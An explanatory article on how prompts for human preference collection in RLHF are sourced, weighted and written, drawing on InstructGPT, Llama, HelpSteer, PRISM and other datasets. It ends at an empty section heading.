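# Sourcing prompts for human preference collection

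## What preference prompts are and where they enter training

A preference prompt is an input to a language model, such as a question or a request, for which people compare two or more of the model's answers. Developers of chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude collect many of these comparisons and train their models on them, a method usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Prompts get less attention than the comparisons or the algorithms, but they determine what the comparisons can be about, since each one is between answers to a particular prompt.

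The method exists because pretraining, a language model's first round of training, does not make it an assistant. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word of text from the internet. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that this objective differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

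RLHF uses human judgment because many requests have no correct answer to train toward. Lambert's lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* compares two poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from ChatGPT. Neither is wrong, and it would be hard to write a rule that picks the better one, but most readers can choose. RLHF relies on judging being far easier than writing. However, each judgment is only relative, so the preferred answer may be the less bad of two wrong ones.

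### One prompt through three stages

Ouyang and colleagues described how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The model is long obsolete, but textbooks still teach its training method, and few later documents describe their prompts in as much detail. One of the paper's sample prompts asks for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, makes friends with a seal and returns home. OpenAI's researchers wrote it to resemble customers' requests. Suppose this prompt is in the prompt pool, the full set of prompts from which a team draws.

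In the first stage, an annotator, a person paid to write prompts or judge answers, reads the prompt and writes the story. The team then trains the model further on many such demonstrations. InstructGPT's demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts. Its annotators had to guess what each prompt's author wanted, and they skipped prompts when the task was very unclear.

The choice of prompts affects the result even at this stage. Ouyang and colleagues also trained versions of the same base model on FLAN and T0, two large compilations of public language tasks, using about a million examples of each. The demonstration-trained model had only 13,000 examples, but they were closer to real use. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, annotators preferred the FLAN model's answers to the demonstration-trained model's only 30% of the time, and the T0 model's only 27%. Public datasets lean toward tasks that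 software can grade, such as classification. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of those customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The example answers also differed, so the test does not isolate the effect of the prompts.

In the second stage, the demonstration-trained model writes four to nine bear stories, and an annotator ranks them from best to worst. Each ranking is broken down into comparisons, which are judgments that one answer is better than another, so four stories give six comparisons and nine give thirty-six. The team uses the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number that is higher for answers people tend to prefer. InstructGPT's comparison set covered about 33,000 prompts. The judgments were noisy, with annotators agreeing with one another about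 73% of the time. Reward models predicted their choices with about 72% accuracy, or about 70% for annotators whose judgments were not in the training data.

Thirty-six comparisons on one prompt are worth much less than thirty-six on different prompts. Ouyang and colleagues found that comparisons from one ranking were so strongly correlated that shuffling them together as if they were independent made the reward model overfit in a single pass, so they had to process all the pairs from a prompt at once. For Llama 2 in 2023, Meta had annotators compare only two answers at a time, mainly to get the greatest diversity of prompts, according to a passage of its report reproduced in *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025).

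In the third stage, people don't write or rank answers. The training program draws the bear prompt, and the policy (the assistant model in training) produces one story. The reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the demonstration-trained model limits how much the policy can exploit flaws in the reward model. InstructGPT's third stage used about 31,000 unlabeled prompts, all from customers. A team can therefore add prompts at this stage without paying for annotation, but training on them relies on the reward model's scores, which can be wrong for kinds of prompts missing from the comparison data.

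The bear story's path is simplified, because OpenAI built three separate datasets and a real prompt may not have passed through all of them. Teams also repeat the second and third stages, collecting new comparisons on the improved policy's answers. In his online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert stresses that comparisons work best when the answers come from the model family being trained. Rankings of an old model's bear stories therefore become less useful as the model changes, but teams can reuse the prompt with new stories.

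Newer training methods rearrange these stages. Chalkidis reports that Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2 used direct preference optimization, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Qwen 2 then added a round that again used unlabeled prompts, with a reward model picking the best and worst of several new answers to each one. A worked example from the AI company Thinking Machines trains a preference model on comparisons that Anthropic published, then uses it to judge several answers to each prompt in a tournament and rewards each answer by its share of wins. Models now also make many of the judgments that people once made, but all of these methods still require someone to supply the prompts.

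### What the reward model's loss averages over

The mathematics of the second stage goes back to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Their model gives each item in a contest a hidden strength *p*, and the probability that a judge picks item *i* over item *j* is *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ). Writing each strength as *e* raised to a score *r*, and dividing top and bottom by the first term, turns this into

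$$P(i > j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j),$$

where σ, the logistic function, maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. As Lambert derives it, this amounts to minimizing the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim D}\Big[-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big)\Big].$$

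Here *x* is the prompt, *y*_c the preferred answer, *y*_r the rejected one, *r*_θ the score from a reward model with adjustable parameters θ, and *D* the set of collected comparisons. If the model gives both bear stories the same score, σ is 0.5 and the loss on that pair is about 0.69. The loss falls to about 0.13 if the preferred story scores two points higher, and rises to about 2.13 if it scores two points lower.

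The formula uses only the difference between the two answers' scores, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. Neither does adding an amount that depends only on the prompt, because both answers share the prompt and the amount cancels. The comparisons therefore show how bear stories rank against each other, but give no direct information about whether a good bear story should score higher than a good answer to a tax question. Before the third stage, Ouyang and colleagues set the overall level by shifting the scores until the annotators' demonstrations averaged zero.

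The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average, and the average runs over whatever prompts the team happened to collect. Grouping the terms by prompt makes this plain:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_x p_D(x)\,\ell_\theta(x),$$

where ℓ_θ(*x*) is the average loss on pairs of answers to prompt *x*, and *p*_D(*x*) is that prompt's share of the data. These shares make up the prompt distribution of the pool. A prompt that nobody collected has a share of zero, and no error on it can raise the loss. Among the customer prompts in InstructGPT's comparison set, 45.6% asked for generated text and 1.9% for extracting information from a passage, so generation had about 24 times the weight of extraction. That ratio came from customers' habits on OpenAI's website, and it need not match anybody's view of how much the two tasks matter.

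A model can learn something about a kind of request even when none of its training prompts are of that kind. Over 96% of InstructGPT's data was English, yet Ouyang and colleagues saw the model summarize code and sometimes follow instructions in other languages. These abilities carried over from other prompts, and almost nothing in the loss would have corrected the model if it had handled such requests badly.

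The third stage maximizes the reward model's score minus the drift penalty, averaged over the prompts in the optimization set and the policy's answers to them. The team can set this prompt distribution separately, as it can for the demonstrations.

### Where prompts can come from

InstructGPT took prompts from both annotators and customers. The table adds the other common sources. User traffic means the prompts people send to a deployed product in ordinary use, and adversarial prompts are those people write to draw a harmful or rule-breaking answer.

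| Source | Who writes the prompts | Why they write them | Who may use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid annotators | Contractors, often through a data vendor | The developer pays for prompts of a given kind | The developer, under its contract with the vendor |
| Adversarial writers | Contractors, staff or outside testers | To draw out harmful answers | The developer, under a contract or testing agreement |
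| User traffic | Customers of a chat product or of a programming interface | To get something done | The company running the product, within its privacy terms and the law |
| Published chat logs | Users of a service whose operator releases their conversations | To get something done, or to try out a model | Anyone who keeps to the publisher's license |
| Model-written text | A language model, on a developer's instructions | The developer wants more prompts or different ones | The developer, within the terms of the model's provider |

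### What laboratories disclose about their prompts

Outsiders know fairly well how three early projects obtained their prompts but little about later ones. Chalkidis searched the public documents of six model families (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen) for answers to the same ten questions, including how the developer selected prompts for human judgment. Most of the answers came from 2022 and 2023 reports. OpenAI described the customer prompts it used for InstructGPT. Anthropic's 2022 paper and Meta's Llama 2 report described annotators who wrote each prompt on the spot and then judged the responses, so there was no existing pool to select from.

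Later reports disclose less about prompt selection. Chalkidis found nothing further for GPT-4 and its successors, or for Claude after the 2022 paper, and nothing at all for Gemma. For Gemini 1.5, Google said only that it sought "coverage of safety policies and use cases". Meta's model card for Llama 4 mentions classifiers that pick out high-quality prompts and responses. Alibaba's Qwen 2 report gives the most detail of the later ones. Alibaba ran an automatic tagger over a large set of instructions, chose representative ones for variety, richness, complexity and completeness of intent, and had models rewrite them into harder versions. It is unclear from the report whether people compared responses to these prompts or whether the prompts were used only for demonstrations.

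Chalkidis suggests several reasons for the decline: commercial secrecy, a shift in reports toward reasoning and other new abilities, the lack of anything new to describe, and the replacement of human judgments by model-written ones. His method cannot distinguish between them, since a report might omit prompt selection for any of these reasons. The omission is unlikely to mean that the work has stopped. Lambert counts writing prompts among the main uses of paid human labor in training today, because the prompts determine the mix of topics that the model trains on.

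*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a broader audit, supports the same conclusion. It scored 13 companies on 100 points of disclosure. Twelve of these concern how a company acquires its data, including the main sources of user data, how users learn that their data is used, the main sources of new human-written data and the instructions its writers receive. The average score on these twelve was 31%. OpenAI earned one point, Anthropic three, Google and Meta four each, and IBM all twelve. The twelve points cover all training data, so they bear on preference prompts only indirectly. IBM's full score supports the view of Wan and colleagues that companies choose how much to reveal, though they also note that copyright lawsuits discourage openness about data.

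When companies explain how they use customers' prompts, the explanation can be hard to find. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a study of six developers' privacy policies, found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not fully cover these details in their main policies and put them in secondary documents, such as a help-center page or a separate training notice.

Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets come closest. Part of the reason is that data vendors' default terms often forbid buyers from publishing the data.

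## Sorting tasks into categories and setting quotas

The mix of prompts determines how much each type of task counts in the reward model's loss, so a team that collects prompts is also choosing what the model will get better at. To choose deliberately, the team needs a task taxonomy (a list of categories for sorting prompts) and a target share for each category. The targets can match current use or reflect the tasks the team wants the model to do well.

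### Copying present use or aiming at chosen tasks

If the prompt pool has the same mix of tasks as user traffic, the loss averages over the requests people really send, so the reward model should be most accurate where users will notice errors. The team also doesn't have to guess what people want. The tasks in FLAN and T0 matched real requests poorly.

However, people's requests depend on what current models can do. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes about 40,000 human comparisons that NVIDIA published. The non-English prompts came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared by April 2023, and annotators expressed weaker preferences on them than on the rest. The team suggests that users may have sent easier requests in other languages because models handled those languages poorly, though the difference might also arise because a different vendor supplied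 the annotators. If the first explanation is right, a prompt pool that copies such traffic contains few of the harder requests that people would make of a better model.

Samples of user traffic also go out of date. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied Codex, OpenAI's tool for handing work to an AI agent that can run commands and edit files on its own. Weekly users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026, fastest among people who were not software developers. The share of individual users who asked for at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold. A prompt pool copied from January's requests would still have contained very few of these long tasks in June.

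Teams that aim at chosen tasks usually start from the model's weaknesses. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta made prompts more complex after each training round to target areas where the model lagged. For mathematics, Meta drew up a taxonomy of skills and asked people to write questions for the weak ones. For the chat training in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA tested the model on internal benchmarks after each round and collected data for the areas where it did badly. NVIDIA kept a similar mix for the next model but added new preference data and put more emphasis on language mixing, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). Under this approach, a weakness that the benchmarks don't measure gets no extra prompts. With a fixed budget, adding prompts for weak areas also means collecting fewer for others.

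Even a team that wants its prompts to match current use has to decide whether to count users or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), because the share of agent tasks depends on that choice. Johnston and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of active individual users had used Codex, an agent, in the previous 28 days, but that Codex produced 16.5% of the group's combined output tokens from Codex and ChatGPT.

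### From ten use cases to agent tasks

OpenAI's contractors sorted InstructGPT's prompts into ten categories. The shares below don't exactly match raw traffic, because OpenAI first removed duplicates and kept only about 200 prompts per organization. The examples come from OpenAI's published sample prompts.

| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% | Write a Facebook ad aimed at parents |
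| Open question answering | 12.4% | Say who built the Statue of Liberty |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | Suggest ten science fiction books |
| Chat | 8.4% | Play a sarcastic chatbot |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | Translate a sentence into Spanish |
| Summarization | 4.2% | Summarize a text for a second-grader |
| Classification | 3.5% | Rate a text's sarcasm from 1 to 10 |
| Other | 3.5% | Look up "cowboy" on Google |
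| Closed question answering | 2.6% | Give the moral of a story included in the prompt |
| Extraction | 1.9% | List the place names in an article |

Later taxonomies sort by capability instead. The next table compares Meta's categories for Llama 3 with those of HelpSteer3. The categories match only roughly, and I have merged Llama 3's exam questions with its reasoning and tool-use data.

| Category | Llama 3 comparisons | Llama 3 demonstrations | HelpSteer3 comparisons |
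|---|---|---|---|
| General | 82.0% | 52.7% | 46.0% |
| Code | 6.9% | 14.9% | 21.9% |
| Multilingual | 5.2% | 3.0% | 19.9% |
| Reasoning, tools, exams or science | 5.9% | 29.3% | 12.2% |
| Long documents | none listed | 0.1% | none listed |

General English made up a much larger share of Llama 3's comparisons than of its demonstrations. Meta said only that it curated the two sets differently. One likely reason is that programs can check much code and mathematics, so models could write demonstrations in those areas in bulk, while general requests needed human judgment.

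HelpSteer3's four categories also determined who judged the responses. Science prompts went to annotators with relevant degrees, code prompts to people who had worked in software, and prompts in other languages to fluent speakers. Wang and colleagues argue that preference data has to broaden as people use models for more tasks, citing programming, where users have moved from short snippets to long debugging sessions. NVIDIA trained the model in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) on HelpSteer3, together with votes from the public model-comparison site Arena and a synthetic safety set.

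None of these lists has a category for long agent tasks. NVIDIA's list for Nemotron 3 Ultra has several: terminal use, office work, software engineering, search and general tool calling. It also covers mathematics, code, science, safety, chat, instruction following, questions about long documents, reasoning puzzles, structured output and general usability. Many of these areas rely on automatic checks such as software tests, and human preferences matter mainly for chat. With so many areas, each got only a few examples in any training batch, which weakened its learning signal. NVIDIA therefore trained more than ten specialist models, then trained the main model to imitate each one on prompts from its area, with an adjustable weight per area.

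*Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) introduced 6,858 comparisons in which Arena users asked two anonymous agents to build a website and voted for the better one. The tasks fall into seven categories: games, simulations, designs based on a reference, content-creation tools, brand sites, consumer products and data applications.

For agent tasks, it also matters whether a quota counts examples or tokens. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on a pair of coding models, lists two demonstration sets with the same number of agentic coding samples, one with written-out reasoning and one without. The set without reasoning made up about 30% of the tokens, and the set with reasoning must have made up about 45%, since the other two components took 22% and 3%. In Llama 3's demonstrations, long documents were 0.11% of examples but about 5% of tokens. NVIDIA set the shares for one of Nemotron 3 Ultra's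 specialist models by tokens for this reason. Counting tokens makes sense for demonstrations because the model learns from every token of the answer. For a reward model, it makes more sense to count comparisons, because each comparison counts once in the loss however long the answers are.

A category can also matter to users without needing preference comparisons. Meta found that using only short texts in preference training did not hurt Llama 3's handling of long texts, as long as the demonstrations had covered long texts well.

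### Tagging the prompts

Quotas require a person or a program to assign each prompt to a category. OpenAI's contractors did this by reading the prompts. They also labeled other attributes, such as whether a prompt was ambiguous or placed explicit constraints on the answer. About a quarter of the comparison prompts had such constraints. OpenAI changed these attributes during the project, so some prompts lack some labels.

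A classifier, a model trained to assign labels from a fixed list, can handle far more prompts. Meta trained its small 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to give each example a coarse label such as "mathematical reasoning" and a fine one such as "geometry and trigonometry".

Classifier errors do the most damage in small categories. OpenAI ran a language detector over InstructGPT's prompts, and it marked about 4% as non-English, but the team suspected the true figure was 1% or less. If so, at least three quarters of the prompts marked as non-English were in English, and a non-English quota filled using those labels would have contained mostly English prompts.

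Both methods need a list of categories in advance. Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *#InsTag*, did without one by asking ChatGPT to describe the intentions behind each prompt in its own words. This produced over 100,000 different tags, many of them variants of one another, and the team cleaned them in four steps:

1. They dropped tags that appeared fewer than 20 times, which left 8,541.
2. They merged differences of capitalization, punctuation and word ending, such as "information_retrieval" and "Information Retrieval", which left 7,157.
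3. They clustered tags with similar meanings, such as "request for information" and "request for more information", which left 6,587.
4. They merged tags that nearly always occurred together, such as "mathematics" and "math problem".

GPT-4 then judged that all of a prompt's tags were correct in 96.1% of sampled cases, and that a tag kept the same meaning across prompts in 86.6%. The second figure matters more for quotas, because a quota on a tag whose meaning shifts collects a mixture of different kinds of prompts. Humans checked only 40 cases. The majority vote of three annotators approved all of them, though the annotators agreed only moderately on whether tags were correct.

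Researchers can also combine a fixed list of categories with categories found by clustering the data. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) covers 177,000 tools that agents can call. A language model assigned each tool to one of 12 broad groups, then to one of about 400 narrower ones, and finally to one of 18,796 work tasks listed by the US Department of Labor. Separately, the researchers clustered descriptions of the software that offers the tools. The official list allows comparison with other studies, and clustering can reveal uses that the list doesn't include.

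### Task mix and prompt quality in public datasets

Researchers can use a model to tag prompts in preference datasets published with few labels. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) used a Llama model to sort the prompts in five public datasets into 12 task categories and rate their clarity, specificity and structure. One dataset contained only code. In the other four, 38% to 51% of prompts were requests for information, such as an explanation or a fact. Editing, role play, brainstorming and planning mostly made up 1% to 6% each. Brainstorming made up 11.2% of InstructGPT's prompts, but the definitions and taggers differ too much for a close comparison.

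The model rated over 75% of prompts as good or excellent in every dataset except HelpSteer2, where it rated 35% as average or worse, often because those prompts lacked context or left the user's intent unclear. HelpSteer2's prompts come mostly from real ChatGPT conversations, and real users often write such prompts. Filtering for well-written prompts may therefore make a pool less like actual use.

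Filtering changed the mix of tasks in Djuhera and colleagues' preference data. They kept examples that had good prompts and a preferred answer that a separate reward model also scored higher. Most of the examples came from TuluDPO, the largest dataset. The filtered mixture had less information seeking than TuluDPO (31% against 38%), less reasoning (5.6% against 9.1%) and much more code (21.5% against 12.4%). Two models trained on the mixture were slightly worse at following precise instructions than the same models trained on TuluDPO. One scored 79.4% on a standard test, down from 80.4%.

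The team then added 17,000 mathematics and code examples, followed by 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning examples with prompts of only average quality, and the same model's score rose to 81.1%. These differences are small, and the additions changed the amount of data as well as the mix, so the experiment doesn't show how much the mix alone contributed. Meta had a similar experience with Llama 3, though, when a strict quality filter on coding data lowered benchmark scores by removing too many challenging prompts.

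### A worked example of floors and weights

Suppose a team can afford to label 10,000 prompts, and its traffic has the same mix of categories as InstructGPT's table. A random sample would contain about 4,560 generation prompts and 190 extraction prompts. If the team compares a new model with an old one on the extraction prompts, and the true win rate is near 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 190), or 3.6 percentage points, so a measured win rate of 55% could easily be due to chance. With 500 extraction prompts, the standard error would be 2.2 points, and 55% would be fairly good evidence of an improvement.

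The team therefore sets a floor of 500 prompts per category. Five categories fall below it, so they get 500 each, or 2,500 in total. The other five share the remaining 7,500 in proportion to their traffic. Together they have 84.2% of traffic, and generation has 45.6%, so generation gets 7,500 × 45.6 / 84.2, or about 4,060 prompts.

| Category | Random sample | With floor | Weight to restore traffic |
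|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 4,560 | 4,060 | 1.12 |
| Open question answering | 1,240 | 1,100 | 1.12 |
| Brainstorming | 1,120 | 1,000 | 1.12 |
| Chat | 840 | 750 | 1.12 |
| Rewriting | 660 | 590 | 1.12 |
| Summarization | 420 | 500 | 0.84 |
| Classification | 350 | 500 | 0.70 |
| Other | 350 | 500 | 0.70 |
| Closed question answering | 260 | 500 | 0.52 |
| Extraction | 190 | 500 | 0.38 |

Generation loses about 500 prompts, but its standard error rises only from 0.74 to 0.78 points. Finding the rare prompts is the bigger problem. Extraction requests make up 1.9% of traffic, so the team would have to tag about 26,300 prompts to find 500 of them, or pay annotators to write some.

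The last column allows the team to undo the change in proportions. If category *c* has share *q*_c in traffic and share *p*_c in the pool, its weight is *w*_c = *q*_c / *p*_c, and

$$\sum_c p_c\,w_c\,\ell_c(\theta) = \sum_c q_c\,\ell_c(\theta),$$

where ℓ_c(θ) is the average loss on prompts in that category. Extraction is 5% of the pool and 1.9% of traffic, so each extraction prompt counts 0.38 times. The weighted loss matches traffic, but its extraction part now rests on 500 prompts instead of 190. Uneven weights make overall averages a little noisier. By a standard approximation from survey statistics, (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*², the weighted pool measures an overall win rate about as precisely as 9,500 unweighted prompts would.

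The team needs the weights to estimate how users overall would rate the new model, but it can train without them if it wants the model to improve at extraction. Training without them gives extraction about 2.6 times the influence it has in traffic. Weights cannot make up for missing prompts. If the pool had only ten extraction prompts, each would have to count 19 times to restore their traffic share, and the reward model could memorize them.

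### Where taxonomies go wrong

The most visible failure is a large "other" category. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected real sessions between open-source developers and coding agents and had a model sort the developers' prompts into eight intents. The biggest category was "other", at 31.5%, followed by understanding existing code, at 18.2%. Managing versions with git, writing new code and debugging each had about 12%. The model saw each prompt without the surrounding conversation, so "other" probably includes many replies like "yes, try that", which make no sense alone. Supplying the preceding conversation, as Baumann and colleagues did when labeling whether the user was pushing back, might shrink "other".

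Quotas based on these shares would give the most prompts to the category that the team understands least. The floor in the worked example has a milder form of this problem, since it raises "other" from 350 to 500 prompts even though the team has no reason to want more of them. The team would do better to leave "other" without a floor, read a sample of it, and create new categories for the kinds of task that appear often.

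Labels can also hide subject matter. InstructGPT's categories describe what the model should do with text, but not what the text is about. OpenAI's samples of open question answering include both a history question and a calculus question, so the table doesn't show how much mathematics the pool contained. HelpSteer3's multilingual category combines 13 languages and doesn't separate tasks. Indonesian makes up only 2.1% of it, about 170 comparisons, so a floor for the whole category would not ensure enough Indonesian data. Setting a floor for every combination of task and language would take many more prompts. Ten tasks in 13 languages make 130 combinations, and a floor of 500 for each would require 65,000 prompts. A more practical plan is to record both labels for every prompt and set floors only for the few combinations that matter most.

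Categories lag behind new uses. In 2022, OpenAI's example of an "other" prompt was a request to look something up on Google. By 2026, search was a separate area in Nemotron 3 Ultra's training, and Johnston and colleagues found that 21.9% of ChatGPT turns and 60.3% of Codex turns used at least one outside tool. The lag is easy to miss because new requests can still fit old categories. Under InstructGPT's list, a request to build a working website would probably count as generation, the same category as a request for a story about a bear. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* uses seven categories for websites alone.

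Open-ended tagging of recent traffic can catch such changes, but the cleaning steps can then remove them. Lu and colleagues' cutoff of 20 appearances removed more than 90% of the original tags. The clustering in *How are AI agents used?* could not form a group from less than 0.3% of the data. Because new uses are rare at first, a team looking for them should read some of what these cutoffs discard.

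## Prompts written by annotators

The most direct way to fill a quota is to pay people to write prompts for it. Annotators can start before a product has users and can write for categories that are rare in traffic. The team also chooses their instructions, and even one sentence of instruction can change the topics they write about.

### InstructGPT's three kinds of prompt

OpenAI took most of InstructGPT's prompts from customers, but it also asked contractors to write three kinds. For plain prompts, contractors made up any task they liked, as long as the tasks varied. For few-shot prompts, they wrote an instruction and several worked examples. For user-based prompts, they wrote tasks to match use cases that people had named when applying for access to OpenAI's API.

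OpenAI could turn each few-shot instruction into many training prompts. Suppose a contractor writes "Give the sentiment for a tweet" and five tweets, each labeled positive or negative. OpenAI removes the label from one tweet and builds a prompt from the instruction, the other four labeled tweets and the unlabeled one. The missing label is the target answer. Doing this for each tweet gives five prompts, and in general *K* examples give *K* prompts. OpenAI also sampled different sets of examples for the same instruction. If each prompt shows only two of the other four tweets, one instruction gives 5 × 6 = 30 prompts.

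This multiplication helps explain why contractors wrote 89% of the prompts in InstructGPT's demonstration set. Their prompts had a median length of 324 tokens, and the answers 18. Customers' prompts in that set had a median length of 67 tokens, and the answers 39. Contractors wrote only 20% of the prompts in the comparison set and none in the reinforcement learning set.

Few-shot prompts suit demonstrations better than comparisons, because annotators have little to compare when the answer is a single word. Thirty prompts about tweets also cover only one task. A team that tests on some of these prompts should put all the prompts from one instruction in either the training set or the test set, much as OpenAI split customers' prompts by organization.

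### Writing on the spot

Other teams collect the prompt and the judgment in one sitting. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how Anthropic did this. A crowdworker opened a chat with a model and asked for help with any text-based task. The model gave two replies, the worker picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Only the opening message had to come from the worker's imagination, since later messages could respond to the model's replies. (Anthropic used a similar interface to collect harmful answers, which the next section covers.)

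Anthropic mostly let workers decide what "helpful" meant, hoping that variety would make up for the lack of close checking. Its researchers guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge answers well, so they checked samples of workers' writing rather than the choices workers made. When the researchers later compared their own choices with workers' choices on about 320 examples, the two groups agreed only about 63% of the time.

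Payment affected the data too. Bai and colleagues found it easier to get very good conversations on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour, than on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where they paid by the task. Mechanical Turk workers were much faster, though, and produced about 80% of the data.

### Writing to a brief

Meta's annotators for Llama 2 in 2023 also wrote a prompt and then chose between two answers, but Meta told them how difficult to make the prompt. They started with fairly simple prompts and moved to more complex ones over 14 weekly batches, totaling about 1.4 million comparisons. Meta then sampled answers to prompts from each batch and scored them with a reward model. The scores fell from batch to batch, which Meta took as a sign that the prompts were getting harder.

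Comparisons alone don't put scores for different prompts on a common scale, but Meta found that its reward models' scores matched annotators' absolute ratings fairly well. Prompt length would have been a poor measure of difficulty, since the average prompt grew only from 25 tokens in the first batch to 32 in the last.

Meta selected annotators with four tests, which covered grammar, reading and writing style, judgment on sensitive topics, agreement with Meta's own ratings, and the ability to write good answers. As Meta described them, none of the tests included writing a prompt.

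A brief can also specify the mix of tasks. Hugging Face's *No Robots* (2023) is a public dataset of 10,000 prompts and answers, all written by skilled annotators. Hugging Face copied InstructGPT's category shares almost exactly; the main change was replacing "other" with coding. A team without customers can borrow a prompt distribution this way, but that distribution will reflect how OpenAI's early customers used its models. The dataset contains demonstrations rather than comparisons, so a team would have to collect new answers and judgments to get preference data. The license also prohibits commercial use.

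Hugging Face's published sample item is about a chatbot named Bunny that stutters and is unsure of its answers. It closely resembles one of OpenAI's published sample prompts, about a sarcastic chatbot named Marv, and the user asks simple factual questions in both. One item can't show how common such resemblances were, but writers tend to imitate the examples in a brief. It helps to give each group of writers different examples, or to describe the kind of task without showing one.

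### How one sentence changes the topics

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), compared different instructions directly. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, and 1,396 of them went on to hold a total of 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Before each conversation, participants chose one of three types:

1. Unguided: talk to the model about anything.
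2. Values: talk about something important to you or that represents your values, for example to do with work, religion, family, politics or culture.
3. Controversy: talk about something on which people in your community, culture or country would disagree.

Each person was supposed to hold two conversations of each type. Some lost count or misunderstood, and the final shares were 39% unguided, 31% values and 30% controversy.

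Software grouped 70% of the opening prompts into 22 topics and left the rest unassigned. Unguided conversations were more often about popular culture, recipes and travel. The values instruction drew more prompts about relationships, job searches and religion, and the controversy instruction drew more about gender and LGBTQ+ identity, abortion and the Israel–Palestine conflict. Only climate change had no significant association with conversation type.

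The writers' backgrounds mattered less than the type of conversation. After accounting for conversation type, Kirk and colleagues found that 11% of the links they tested between personal characteristics and topics were statistically significant, at a threshold that about 1% would pass by chance. For instance, older people asked more about elections and travel than younger people did.

The instruction also affected which models people preferred. Zephyr-7b, a small open model, ranked high in controversy conversations but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. So if a team gives its writers only one of these instructions, its conclusion about which answers people like may depend on which one it chose.

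### Topics that converge

Prompts become repetitive when a few people write most of them. At Anthropic, roughly 20 crowdworkers accounted for about 80% of the data. One way to measure this concentration is to add up the squares of the writers' shares *s*ᵢ and take the inverse:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

The result is the number of equally productive writers who would make an equally concentrated pool. Twenty writers with 4% each add 0.032 to the sum, so the effective number of writers in Anthropic's data was at most about 31, however many others took part.

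A cap on prompts per writer limits the concentration. If nobody writes more than *c* of the *N* prompts, the effective number of writers is at least *N*/*c*. *Xpertbench* (2026), a test of professional tasks from ByteDance's Seed research group, allowed each expert to submit at most three prompts, so its 1,346 tasks required at least 449 people. For a pool of 10,000 prompts, the same cap would require more than 3,300 writers, while a cap of 50 would require at least 200, which is more realistic for most teams.

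Anthropic also discouraged workers from repeating themselves, but Bai and colleagues suspected that this pushed experienced workers toward esoteric conversations. A gentler way to reduce repetition is to assign each writer a different category from the team's taxonomy in each batch, so that writers don't have to keep inventing new subjects. PRISM's results suggest that a one-sentence assignment is enough to change the topic.

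Many different writers can still converge on similar prompts if they all write at the same time. PRISM's participants wrote between November 22 and December 22, 2023, weeks after the war in Gaza began, and their topics included the Israel–Palestine conflict, global war and holiday planning. Spreading the work over several months would reduce this effect. Convergence shows up as near-duplicates, repeated opening phrases and a few topics that make up a large share of the pool. Some overlap is useful, however. In PRISM, seven religious and seven nonreligious people asked whether God exists, which lets researchers compare their judgments on the same question.

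### Tasks the writer does not need done

Paid writers usually have no use for the answer, and this affects what they ask. In PRISM's survey, 37% of participants who had used language models said they used them for professional work, and 27% for programming help. Yet none of the 22 prompt topics was programming, and the only one clearly about work was job searches. This is partly because two of the three instructions steered people toward values and controversy, and because the models were prompted to keep answers to 50 words or fewer. Still, greetings and questions about the weather each formed a topic, and one might expect such prompts from people who had to type something.

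Conversation length is another sign that annotators may not need the answers they ask for. PRISM required at least two turns and asked people to vary the length between two and ten, but the number of conversations still going dropped sharply after the second turn. Someone who needed a usable answer would be more likely to continue until they had one.

Seed documents give writers something real to work on. The team hands out a lease, a set of meeting notes or a table of sales figures, and asks writers what they would want done with it. The annotator can then check answers against the document. OpenAI's user-based prompts similarly started from a customer's stated use case. Many prompts about the same document may resemble each other, so the cap should apply to documents as well as to writers. Writers can also bring tasks from their own jobs if they remove confidential details.

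### Questions the writer cannot judge

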